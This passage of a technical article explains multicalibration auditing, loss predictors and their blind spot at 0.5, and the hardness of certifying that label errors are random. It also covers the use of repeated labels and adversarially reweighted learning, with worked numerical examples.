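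Correcting one region may worsen the predictions in another that overlaps it, so the algorithm sometimes returns to a region it has already corrected. It cannot continue forever, because each correction lowers the population's average loss by at least γα² if every region contains at least a share γ of the population. The average squared distance between the starting prediction of 1/2 and the true probabilities is at most 1/4. With γ = 5% and α = 0.1, the algorithm therefore makes at most 0.25/0.0005 = 500 corrections, however many regions the class contains. This count assumes exact averages, but the paper proves a bound of the same order for estimated ones.

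A longer version of the algorithm achieves full multicalibration by also dividing each region by predicted value. For example, it might correct only the members of a region whose current prediction is about 0.2.

These corrections sacrifice almost no accuracy. The paper proves that for any existing model, there is a multicalibrated model whose squared error exceeds the original's by less than 6α. If the new predictions differ greatly from the old ones, the new model is more accurate.

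A model can do as well as strong competitors on loss and still have a systematic error in some region, so low loss does not prove that it is multicalibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes *omniprediction*, which requires a predictor to do as well as a benchmark class on every loss function in a large family. Multicalibration over a rich class of subgroups guarantees omniprediction. But *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that omniprediction requires neither multicalibration nor even calibration, because moving any prediction closer to the true probability preserves omniprediction but can break calibration. For example, a model might predict 0.5 for everyone in a group where half always have the outcome and half never do. If the trainer raises the prediction to 0.8 for those who always have it, their squared loss falls from 0.25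 to 0.04, but the model is no longer calibrated, because everyone with a prediction of 0.8 has the outcome.

### Why the search can be slow

The algorithm checks every rule's region, so its running time is proportional to the number of rules. For each of 20 yes-or-no features, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore the feature, which gives 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion rules. A faster search would have to find a bad region without checking every one.

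That task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem in learning theory. A *weak agnostic learner* for a rule class receives labeled examples. Whenever some rule in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must return a predictor that also beats chance, though perhaps by less. The learner is called "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly.

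An auditor can use such a learner by supplying the residuals as labels, because a rule that correlates with the residuals is a witness. A learner can also use an auditor. Suppose a model predicts 1/2 for everyone, and each rule c returns +1 to guess that the label is 1 and −1 to guess that it is 0. Then

E[(y − 1/2) · c(x)] = 1/2 − (error rate of c).

A witness with a correlation of 0.03 is thus a classifier with an error rate of 47%, so a fast auditor that never misses a witness would also give a fast weak learner for the class. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that auditing and weak learning are equivalent in general, up to polynomial factors. Under cryptographic assumptions, this implies that for some classes the running time must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of rules.

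Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, independently proved a similar equivalence for audits that compare acceptance rates or false positive rates across subgroups. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. If the population is split evenly by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. Finding such cases requires searching combinations of attributes. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time auditor can succeed on every distribution, even if the subgroups are defined only by conjunctions such as "black and female" or by linear thresholds.

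This is a worst-case result. Kearns and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for each data set separately, so a learning method that works well on some data can also audit a model on those data. They used linear regression to search the Communities and Crime data set for regions defined by any linear threshold on 18 protected attributes. This let them train useful classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across all such regions. Finding no region with such a method is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method may have missed a region. Some labels follow a rule but look random to every fast auditor.

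A gap in false positive rates also does not prove excess error. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of a forecaster who, for each of ten days, predicts an 80% chance of rain in a wet city and 20% in a dry one. It rains on eight days in the wet city and two in the dry one. The best yes-or-no forecasts would be rain every day in the wet city and no rain in the dry one. Their false positive rates would be 100% and 0%, although nobody could have done better with the available information. The residuals of the original forecasts average zero in each city, so an audit of them would show no error.

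### Forecasting a model's loss

An auditor can also train a second model, called a *loss predictor*, to predict the first model's loss. Engineers use loss predictors to choose which new data to label, or to decide when a model should pass a case to a human. Gollakota and colleagues asked when a loss predictor can do better than an estimate of the loss based only on the model's own probabilities.

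The theory covers yes-or-no labels and *proper* losses, whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Squared loss and cross-entropy are proper. The theory assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, so cross-entropy needs some limit on extreme predictions.

The model's probabilities already imply an estimate of its loss. If labels really were 1 with probability p, the expected squared loss would be

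H(p) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Gollakota and colleagues call this *self-estimate* the self-entropy predictor. A loss predictor LP may use the input as well as p(x), but not the label. Someone with the label could calculate the loss exactly, so the theory does not use rules like those of Lahoti and colleagues, which take the label as an input. The *advantage* of a loss predictor is the amount by which its squared forecasting error is lower than that of the self-estimate:

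adv(LP) = E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − LP)²].

The following table compares two regions in which the labels behave like coin flips.

| Region | Prediction | True rate | Actual loss | Self-estimate | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A method that looks only for high loss would flag both regions. But all the loss in the coin-flip region is irreducible, while in the misjudged region the model has an excess loss of 0.09 and its actual loss is more than twice its self-estimate.

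A model failure can also make the actual loss lower than the self-estimate. If the model predicts 0.2 where the true rate is 0.05, the actual loss is 0.07 and the self-estimate is 0.16. The model overestimates the risk for these people, and a loss predictor can detect this too.

The same comparison distinguishes the two towns. In both, the squared loss is 0.0025 for 9,500 people and 0.9025 for the other 500. The self-estimate is 0.0475 for everyone, because every prediction is either 5% or 95%. In Southtown, nobody can tell from the inputs whose label the clerk flipped, so the best forecast for each person is the average loss, 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. This equals the self-estimate, so no loss predictor has a positive advantage. In Northtown, if the 500 people make up the whole district, a loss predictor with access to addresses can forecast every loss exactly, which gives it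 an advantage of 0.038.

### The two-sided theorem

Let F be a class of loss predictors. From each predictor f in F, Gollakota and colleagues construct the test function

c = (f − H(p)) · H′(p),

where H′ is the slope of H. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. Their theorem states that

½ · max adv over F ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(max adv over F′),

where C is the class of these test functions. The larger class F′ also contains predictors that move from the self-estimate toward some f, or away from it, by part or all of the difference between the two. If a loss predictor has an advantage, there is thus a region, or a weighted set of examples, where the model's probabilities are wrong. A witness of this form can likewise be turned into a loss predictor with an advantage.

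The left half of the theorem has a short proof. Any proper loss satisfies

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) · H′(p).

For squared loss and y = 1, the right side is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)², as it should be. The actual loss therefore differs from the self-estimate by r = (y − p) · H′(p), which is the residual times a known factor. Let g = LP − H(p) be the loss predictor's change to the self-estimate. Then

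adv(LP) = E[r²] − E[(r − g)²] = 2E[gr] − E[g²] ≤ 2E[g · H′(p) · (y − p)].

The last expression is twice the correlation between the residual and the test function g · H′(p). So if the advantage is at least a, the correlation is at least a/2.

To prove the right half, suppose a function δ with values between −1 and 1 satisfies E[δ · H′(p) · (y − p)] = β > 0. The auditor adds βδ to the self-estimate. The same algebra gives an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²], which is at least β².

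Suppose the misjudged region is a tenth of the data, and a loss predictor raises the estimate there from 0.16 to 0.34. Then g = 0.18, H′(0.2) = 0.6 and the average residual is 0.3. The correlation is 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.0032, which happens to equal the advantage. If F contains only this predictor, the theorem places the multicalibration error between 0.0016 and 0.057. The range is wide because the upper limit is a square root, so a small advantage only loosely bounds the size of the worst violation.

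The theorem also shows how much the ability to find errors depends on the information available. Gollakota and colleagues discuss a model that screens X-rays, trained on data from several hospitals. One of the hospitals may also have doctors' observations and patients' histories. Even if no rule based on the X-rays can find an error, a simple rule based on the extra records may find one. The hospital could then see a pattern in errors that would look random to the company that trained the model.

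Some neural networks have two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss. By the theorem, if the loss output ends up predicting the loss much better than the self-estimate does, the prediction output still has errors that the trainer could correct. Gollakota and colleagues add that the loss output may still be useful during training, because it can reveal regions where the predictions are wrong.

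### The blind spot at one half

Under squared loss, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1. The self-estimate is also 0.25, so it is always exact, and no loss predictor can improve on it. Suppose the true rate of label 1 in a region is 90% and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone there. The best prediction, 0.9, would have an expected loss of 0.09, so the model has an excess loss of 0.16, but no loss predictor has a positive advantage.

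The match between actual loss and self-estimate in the coin-flip region is therefore not evidence that the labels there are coin flips. The problem extends to nearby predictions, because H′(p) = 1 − 2p is only 0.1 at p = 0.45. A model that predicts close to 0.5 for an unfamiliar group can be badly wrong about the group while its losses look normal.

Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with blind spots at different predictions. For example, an auditor can add 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the label is 1. This moves the blind spot to a prediction of 0.7 without changing which prediction is best. In the region with a true rate of 90%, the actual loss becomes 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61 and the self-estimate becomes 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the auditor can detect the error. An auditor can also avoid the blind spot by predicting the residual instead of the loss, since the residual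 averages 0.4 in this region.

### Tests on bank customers and photographs

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public data sets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of model, including naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. They measured each model's multicalibration error as its largest calibration error across 13 subgroups of the credit data or 15 of the marketing data. The subgroups combined features such as occupation, education and gender. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor to estimate each model's squared loss from its inputs and predictions.

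Every kind of loss predictor had a larger advantage over models with a higher multicalibration error. In a second test, the researchers used only neural networks as loss predictors and measured the advantage within each subgroup. The advantage over naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees was larger in subgroups with worse calibration. The advantage over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, was negligible in every subgroup.

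These results fit the theorem, but the researchers measured error only in subgroups they had named in advance, whereas the theorem concerns test functions built from the loss predictors. The experiments support the link between predictable loss and poor calibration. Because they did not include deliberately flipped labels, they do not test how well a loss predictor separates a neglected group from label noise in practice.

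Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ran a related test on photographs. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network, the loss predictor, to predict each classifier's mistakes from its internal features. The loss predictor's advantage changed little during the classifier's training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for standard classifiers, and it also grew after *temperature scaling*, which corrects overconfidence by dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same number. This suggests that the classifiers' features contained information about their mistakes that a uniform correction could not use. Ensembles of five classifiers showed little growth on CIFAR-100, or on a dataset of car models where the other methods left room for improvement. But they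 plotted the change since the first round of training, so a flat curve does not prove that the advantage was zero.

### How large a gap can arise by chance

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far luck alone can raise the error rate in a region. For n independent examples, the probability that an observed error rate differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If an auditor searches M regions, the *union bound* adds up their probabilities, so the chance that any region is off by t or more is at most 2M · e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

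t = √(ln(40M) / (2n)).

With 1,000 regions of 500 examples each, t is about 0.10, so an excess error below about 10 percentage points may be due to chance, even if the auditor knows the lowest achievable error rate in each region. With 50 examples in each region, this threshold is about 33 points.

| Regions searched | 50 examples each | 500 examples each | 5,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
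| 1 | 19 points | 6 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 33 points | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 42 points | 13 points | 4.2 points |

Making regions ten times smaller raises the threshold much more than searching a thousand times as many of them. This makes excess errors in small groups harder to detect. For example, a 2% minority in a data set of 10,000 people has 200 members, and the threshold in a search over 1,000 regions of that size is 16 points.

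Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative threshold because it holds for any error rate, while error rates near 5% fluctuate much less than those near 50%. In the earlier example with 800 rules and 1,000 people per region, chance alone would put the worst region's error rate about 2 points above average, but the formula gives a threshold of 7 points. An auditor who finds a 4-point gap in that example should test it on fresh data before dismissing it.

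The formula also shows why the rule class has to be small. If the class includes a separate rule for each of 10,000 people, the auditor will flag every flipped label as a one-person region with a 100% error rate. At n = 1 the threshold is above 100 points, so none of these findings counts as evidence. Larger regions do not help if the class allows any set of people. Such a class has 2^10,000 rules, including one that picks out exactly the 500 people with flipped labels, and the threshold for a region of 500 is again above 100 points.

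Kearns and colleagues call the corresponding mistake in fairness audits "overfitting" a fairness constraint. For classes with infinitely many rules, such as linear thresholds, they replace the logarithm of the number of rules with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. Linear thresholds on 18 attributes have a VC dimension of 19, so they cannot pick out an arbitrary set of errors among many thousands of examples.

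The union bound applies only to regions that the auditor fixes before seeing the labels. The full multicalibration algorithm violates this condition because each correction changes the predictions that define the next regions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* solves this with *differential privacy*, a technique that adds noise to answers so that no single record affects them much. However, it needs on the order of log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) samples, compared with about log|C|/(α²γ) for the simple algorithm. At α = 0.1 and γ = 5%, ignoring logarithms and constants, that is about 28 million samples compared with 2,000.

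An auditor can instead search one half of the data and test the few most suspicious regions on the other half. Splitting the data helps when the rule class is very large or when earlier results have guided the search, but it can also raise the threshold. If a region has 500 examples, only about 250 remain for the test, and the threshold for testing ten such regions is 11 points, slightly higher than for searching all 1,000 regions on the full data.

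## Proofs about certifying that the remaining errors are random

If a model's remaining errors are random, more training is pointless and the trainer can safely ignore them. An auditor can't establish this just by searching a rule class and finding no region with excess error, because the errors may follow a rule outside the class or one that the search missed. Whether an algorithm can rule out such a rule depends mainly on what the trainer can assume about the noise and on how many labels each input has.

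### Random, Massart and adversarial noise

Under *random classification noise*, every label flips with the same probability η, which is below 1/2, whatever the input. A model disagrees with a recorded label either when the model is wrong and the label is intact, or when the model is right and the label has flipped. As Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows, a model with a true error rate R therefore has a measured error rate of

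(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

If 5% of labels are flipped, models with true error rates of 2.5% and 10% have measured error rates of 7.25% and 14%. The flips narrow the gap but never change which model has the lower error, so ERM still finds a good model if it has enough data. For a finite set H of rules that includes the true one, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose true error rate is below ε. For 800 rules and ε = δ = 5%, that is about 10,000 examples at a flip rate η of 5% and 830,000 at 45%.

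The true rule's measured error rate is exactly the noise rate η, so a trainer with enough data can estimate η from the error rate of the best rule in H. This works only if H includes the true rule. Otherwise, the best rule's error rate combines noise with real mistakes.

Under *Massart noise*, the flip probability η(x) may vary with the input, as long as it stays below a bound smaller than 1/2. Diochnos considers this more realistic, because human experts find some cases harder to label than others. The true rule still has the lowest measured error rate, but the noise can change how other models rank. Suppose 40% of the labels flip in one half of the population and none in the other. Model A is wrong on 20% of the people in the noisy half, and model B is wrong on 10% of those in the clean half. Their true error rates are 10% and 5%, but their measured rates are 22% and 25%, so ERM prefers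 A. Each mistake in the noisy half adds only a fifth as much to the measured error as a mistake in the clean half, so a group with poor labels counts for less in training even when every example has the same weight.

Under *adversarial noise*, the trainer assumes nothing about which labels are wrong. A learner can then only try to match the best rule in its class, which is called agnostic learning. An adversary who can replace inputs as well as labels is even stronger. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and two rules agree on everyone else but give this group opposite labels. An adversary who controls 4.76% of the examples can make wrongly labeled examples of the group exactly as common as correctly labeled ones. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so no learner can reliably achieve an error rate below 5%. For a target error rate of ε, the general threshold for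 the adversary's share of the examples is ε/(1 + ε), which Diochnos credits to Kearns and Li.

### Labels that follow a rule but look like coin flips

Suppose each person has 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The label is 1 if an odd number of three particular features are yes, and 0 otherwise. This rule, a *parity*, determines every label, but a condition on only one or two features gives no information about the labels. Such a condition leaves at least one of the three features free, and changing that feature flips the label while the person still meets the condition. Half the people who meet any such condition therefore have the label 1.

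A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone would therefore pass an audit with the 800 rules from the earlier example. No predictor of its squared loss would reveal a problem either, because of the blind spot at 0.5. But all of the model's loss is excess error, because the features determine the labels.

With 20 features, an auditor can try all 1,140 sets of three. With 1,000 features and ten hidden ones, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Even so, the hidden set is easy to find if every label is correct. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain that each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the set from a number of examples proportional to the number of features.

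Ordinary neural network training does much worse. Shoshani and Shamir study networks with one hidden layer, which can represent a parity exactly with one more neuron than there are hidden features. They prove that gradient descent with random perturbations, started from random weights, makes almost no progress unless the number of steps or another such quantity is exponential in the number of hidden features. A parity has almost no correlation with a typical neuron's output, so the gradients are tiny and the weights move at random. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) notes informally that samples from such a rule look like random noise until the learner has found the hidden features.

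Gaussian elimination also fails when a few labels are flipped at random, because it adds many equations together. If each label flips with probability η, the sum of L labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^L/2. At a flip rate of 5%, the sum of two labels is correct 90.5% of the time, and the sum of 100 labels only 50.001% of the time. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that when labels are even slightly noisy, the number of steps needed to find k hidden features among n grows like n raised to a multiple of k.

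*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) surveys a closely related task, where each equation contains k of n unknown bits. An algorithm only has to decide whether the labels are noisy sums of these bits or coin flips. The known fast methods look for a few equations whose unknowns all cancel out when added together. If the labels follow the equations, the labels of those few add up to zero unless some have flipped, while coin flips add up to zero only half the time.

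With 1,000 unknowns, six per equation and a flip rate of about 0.4%, an algorithm with unlimited time needs about 2,000 equations. Ignoring constants, Bangachev's new method needs about 250,000, and the previous best fast method needed about a million. No one knows whether a fast method can work with far fewer.

Few neglected groups are likely to be defined by the parity of ten traits, but the example proves that labels can pass every simple test for randomness and still contain no randomness.

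### Detecting a rule is as hard as learning it

Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, prove that deciding whether any rule exists is no easier than finding one, up to polynomial factors. Their tester must answer "structure" if some rule in a class correlates with the labels, and "noise" if the labels are coin flips. A learner can easily do this by training on half the data and checking its predictions on the other half.

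Turning a tester into a learner is harder. Suppose the tester reads m examples. Replacing the true labels with coin flips one at a time must eventually change its answer from "structure" to "noise", so at some position a single label affects the answer. The learner puts a new person's features in that position, tries both labels, and predicts the one that makes "structure" more likely. This prediction beats chance only by an amount of order 1/m, but *boosting*, a standard way to combine many weak predictors, makes it accurate. An auditor therefore cannot generally avoid the work of searching for a region by asking only whether one exists.

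Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that algorithms that must certify their results gain little from being able to choose inputs and request their labels. Somebody with an algorithm that used such queries could apply it to a fixed list of labelled examples. They would invent a random answer for each input the algorithm queries, and keep only the listed examples whose labels match the invented answers.

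If the listed labels are coin flips, the filtering removes half the examples at random. The remaining inputs still look normal, so the algorithm must accept them, and its model is right about half the time on held-out examples. If the labels follow a rule, the algorithm either returns an accurate model or rejects the filtered inputs because their distribution has changed. Either result shows that a rule exists, even though the answers to the algorithm's questions were meaningless. The questions therefore cannot make certification much faster than learning from the list alone.

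### Certifying a linear rule

These results do not rule out certification for every class and every kind of noise. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, gave the first efficient algorithm that tests assumptions about label noise. It covers *halfspaces*, rules that give one label on one side of a flat boundary and the other label on the other side. Their work extends *testable learning*, a framework by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, in which an algorithm either returns a model or rejects the data. It must meet two conditions:

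- *Soundness*: if the algorithm accepts, then with high probability its model's error rate is at most opt + ε, where opt is the error rate of the best halfspace. This must hold for any data distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the data satisfy the stated assumptions, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. Goel and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, that the true boundary passes through the origin, and that the labels have Massart noise with flip rates of at most 1/2 − c for some constant c. Their algorithm then runs in time polynomial in the number of features d and in 1/ε.

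No algorithm can check directly that flips are random, because that would require the flip rate at each input, and the data never contain the same input twice. Goel and colleagues instead check a consequence of randomness that matters for choosing a model. Compare the learned halfspace with any competitor. Let D be the share of the data on which the two disagree, and B the share on which they disagree and the learned halfspace is wrong. Switching to the competitor fixes B and breaks D − B, so the learned halfspace's error rate exceeds the competitor's by

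B − (D − B) = 2B − D.

If the errors are spread evenly at a rate η, then B = ηD, and the difference is −(1 − 2η)D, so the competitor is worse. For example, suppose the two halfspaces disagree on 10% of the data and the learned one has an error rate of 30%. If the errors are spread evenly, the competitor corrects errors on 3% of the data and adds errors on 7%. But if the learned halfspace's errors where the two disagree make up 8% of the data, the competitor corrects 8% and adds only 2%, so the errors have a pattern that another halfspace fits better.

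The algorithm must rule this out for every competitor without trying each one, because the number of competitors grows exponentially with d. Under a standard Gaussian distribution, two halfspaces through the origin disagree on a share of the data equal to the angle between their boundaries divided by 180 degrees. The *disagreement tester* checks that this holds approximately for every competitor at once. It cuts the space into thin slices parallel to the learned boundary. In each slice, it compares the averages of products of a few features with the values expected under the Gaussian. There are only polynomially many such averages, and Goel and colleagues prove that if they match, the share of points on which the learned halfspace and any competitor disagree must be close to the value given by the angle formula.

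For random classification noise, the algorithm runs this test once on all the inputs, which bounds D from below, and once on the misclassified inputs, which bounds B from above. Under Massart noise, the misclassified inputs need not look Gaussian, so they require a different test. They can be seen as a Gaussian sample from which an adversary has removed some points by leaving their labels correct. The *spectral tester* therefore checks only that averages of squared polynomials are not too large. Removing points can't increase a sum of squares, so the test still accepts.

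Acceptance certifies that no halfspace through the origin would do noticeably better, but it does not prove that the errors are random. Errors fully determined by a parity of many features can have the same low-degree averages as random errors, so they can pass these checks.

### Why pure coin flips are the hardest case

If the flip rate is exactly 1/2, the labels contain no information about the inputs. Every model then has a 50% error rate and is optimal, so learning is trivial. Certification is still hard, because an algorithm that accepts must have ruled out every halfspace with an error rate well below 50%.

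Goel and colleagues turn this into a proof. If a fast testable learner accepted coin-flip labels, it could be used to distinguish them from labels that some halfspace partly predicts. To do so, one would run the learner on data of unknown origin and measure the error rate of any model it returned. The labels are probably coin flips if the learner accepts with an error rate near 50%, and they probably have structure if it rejects or returns a model with a clearly lower error rate.

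Earlier research had constructed data for which this is hard. One result relies on *learning with errors*, a problem widely used in cryptography. It resembles noisy parity but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. If learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, as cryptographers believe, certification takes more than polynomial time for small enough ε. A second result needs no such assumption but covers only *statistical query* algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data.

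| Assumption about flips | Time to learn | Time to learn and certify |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, rates at most 1/2 − c | polynomial | polynomial |
| Massart, rates up to 1/2 | d^(log(1/ε)) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Random, rate exactly 1/2 | trivial | d^(1/ε²) |
| Adversarial | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) |

The table omits constants and smaller factors in the exponents, as well as factors that depend only on ε. Its lower bounds hold for statistical query algorithms. At ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 2.3 and 1/ε² is 100.

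### Unbalanced rules and real data

The 2025 result requires a boundary through the origin, which splits Gaussian data in half, so it does not cover a rule that flags 2% of loan applicants. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to boundaries anywhere in the space. If the rarer label covers a share γ of the inputs, the exponent of d in the running time grows with a power of the logarithm of 1/γ or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. This is slower than polynomial time, but statistical query algorithms already need similar time to learn without a certificate.

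Their algorithm also cuts the space into stripes parallel to the learned boundary. It checks that each stripe contains the expected share of the inputs and that the averages of low-degree polynomials within the stripe match their Gaussian values. It then checks that the model agrees with the labels often enough when the examples are reweighted by the square of any low-degree polynomial. For instance, if the maximum flip rate is 25%, weighted agreements must exceed weighted disagreements by at least about 50 percentage points. This check resembles auditing for multicalibration, but it uses smooth weights instead of regions.

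The complexity rises steeply as flip rates approach 50%, because the exponent of d includes a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the maximum flip rate. This factor is 4 when η is 25% and 100 when η is 45%. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms need an exponent of about this size.

Real data rarely meet these assumptions. Yes-or-no features are not Gaussian, and neither are most incomes or medical measurements, so the algorithm may reject data whose flips are random, and a rejection does not show that the errors have a pattern. The bound on flip rates is also restrictive. In logistic regression, the probability of label 1 passes smoothly through 50% at the boundary, so the flip rate there approaches 1/2 even if the model is correct. The theorems show that certification is possible in principle for one simple class, but they do not provide a test that an auditor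 could run on loan or hospital records.

### What a second label adds

All these difficulties arise with one label per input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model predicts a 50% chance for each of a large set of scans. This could be because every scan is truly ambiguous, or because half the bones clearly need a cast and the other half clearly do not, but the model cannot tell which. With one label per scan, both scenarios produce an even mix of labels.

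If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. If the labels are coin flips, the chance that ten pairs all agree is 1 in 1,024. In the parity example, a second label for each input also quickly shows that the labels are fixed, although it does not help find the rule that determines them.

An auditor can also use pairs of labels to measure irreducible error. Let q be the true probability of label 1 for an input and p the model's prediction. The expected squared loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the first term is irreducible and the second is excess. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The auditor can therefore estimate a region's irreducible squared loss as half its disagreement rate, and subtract this from the model's average loss to get the excess. The table applies this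 to four regions where the model predicts 0.5 for everyone.

| Labels in the region | Squared loss | Pairs that disagree | Irreducible loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fixed answers, half of them 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same, with 5% random flips | 0.25 | 9.5% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Label 1 with 90% probability | 0.25 | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

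The last region is the earlier example of the blind spot, and pairs of labels reveal the model's error there.

A second label can also help separate the model's real mistakes from label errors. In the example with 750 apparent errors, 500 came from labels a clerk had flipped and 250 were real mistakes by the model. Suppose a second clerk, who also flips 5% of labels at random, relabels only those 750 people. The new label would differ from the old one for about 475 of the 500 flipped labels and about 12 of the 250 real mistakes. About 90% of the remaining errors would be real mistakes, up from a third.

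Ahdritz and colleagues develop this into a general method. Their predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". It is *higher-order calibrated* if the mixture matches the true probabilities among all inputs that receive the same output. They prove that, for any data distribution, such a predictor's estimate of irreducible uncertainty is correct on average over those inputs. Two labels per input are enough for yes-or-no labels and an uncertainty measure based on squared loss, but other measures can require more.

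To convert an existing model, one groups inputs with similar predictions and records how often each combination of labels occurs in each group. With two classes and two labels per input, the paper's bound requires about 1,000 inputs per group to estimate the mix of label pairs to within 0.1, in the paper's distance measure, with 95% confidence. With ten classes and ten labels per input, it requires about 13 million inputs per group.

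They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They trained a classifier on other photographs with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate it and the other half to test it. Estimates of irreducible uncertainty improved with more labels per photograph, with a significant gain beyond two. Photographs where the method attributed most of the uncertainty to the model often showed objects from unusual angles or in close crops, but people recognized them easily. Most of the photographs where it attributed the uncertainty to the labels were blurry or otherwise ambiguous. The test treated the human labels as the truth, so it did not check whether people were right.

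The method depends on the second label being a fresh, independent draw given the model's input. Annotators who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, which then looks like a fixed truth. Annotators may also see more than the model does, such as a patient's history alongside the X-ray, and so agree on cases that the X-ray alone cannot settle. The auditor would then blame the model for errors it could not avoid. Many outcomes also allow no second draw, because a patient either recovers or does not, and a borrower either repays a given loan or defaults. A second clerk can check the record for errors, but cannot show whether the outcome could have been different.

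## Experiments with an adversary limited to simple regions

A trainer who cannot show that errors are random can still limit which examples get extra weight. Lahoti and colleagues first tested this idea in training in 2020. In their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model sets the weights using only a simple function of each example's features and label. This should increase the weight on a neglected district but not on scattered errors, though their experiments only partly support this expectation.

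### A game between two models

The *learner* h, with parameters θ, is the classifier that the trainer wants. The *adversary* f, with parameters φ, takes an example's features and recorded label and returns a number between 0 and 1. The two models play the game

min over θ of max over φ of Σ λ_φ(x_i, y_i) · ℓ(h_θ(x_i), y_i),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and λ is the weight of an example. Training alternates between two updates. The first holds the weights fixed and changes θ to lower the weighted loss. The second holds the learner fixed and changes φ to raise it, which produces new weights for the next round.

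Without a constraint, the adversary could raise the weighted loss forever by making every weight larger. For n examples, Lahoti and colleagues therefore set

λ_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ_j f_j.

Suppose f is 0.9 on a tenth of the data and 0.1 on the rest. The average of f is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The weight is then 1 + 0.9/0.18 = 6 on that tenth and 1 + 0.1/0.18, or about 1.56, on the rest. The tenth's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 30%.

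In the earlier example of 10,000 people, a clerk flipped 5% of the labels and the model misjudged 250 members of a group of 1,000. If the adversary gives each member of the group a weight of 6 and everyone else 1.56, the 250 real mistakes rise from 2.5% to 7.5% of the total weight, while the flipped labels stay at 5%.

No weight falls below 1, so every example still counts, and the average weight is always 2. Dividing the objective by the total weight, 2n, gives

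½ × (average loss) + ½ × (average loss weighted by f).

So ARL is half ERM and half DRO, with the adversary's functions as the permitted reweightings. If f can equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, the second average can equal the region's loss, however small the region is. ARL therefore protects any region that the adversary can represent, rather than groups above a chosen size as DRO does, provided that the adversary finds the worst region. No theorem guarantees that the alternating updates will find it when the learner is a neural network. A reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper suggested adding theory that would give such a guarantee.

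### Why the adversary has to be simple

The learner was a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Lahoti and colleagues used a linear adversary because they found it performed best on their data sets, though a network similar to the learner was also possible. The linear adversary computes a weighted sum of the features and the label, then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They explain that a more expressive adversary can give weight to finer regions but risks overfitting to outliers. They do not report scores for the alternatives.

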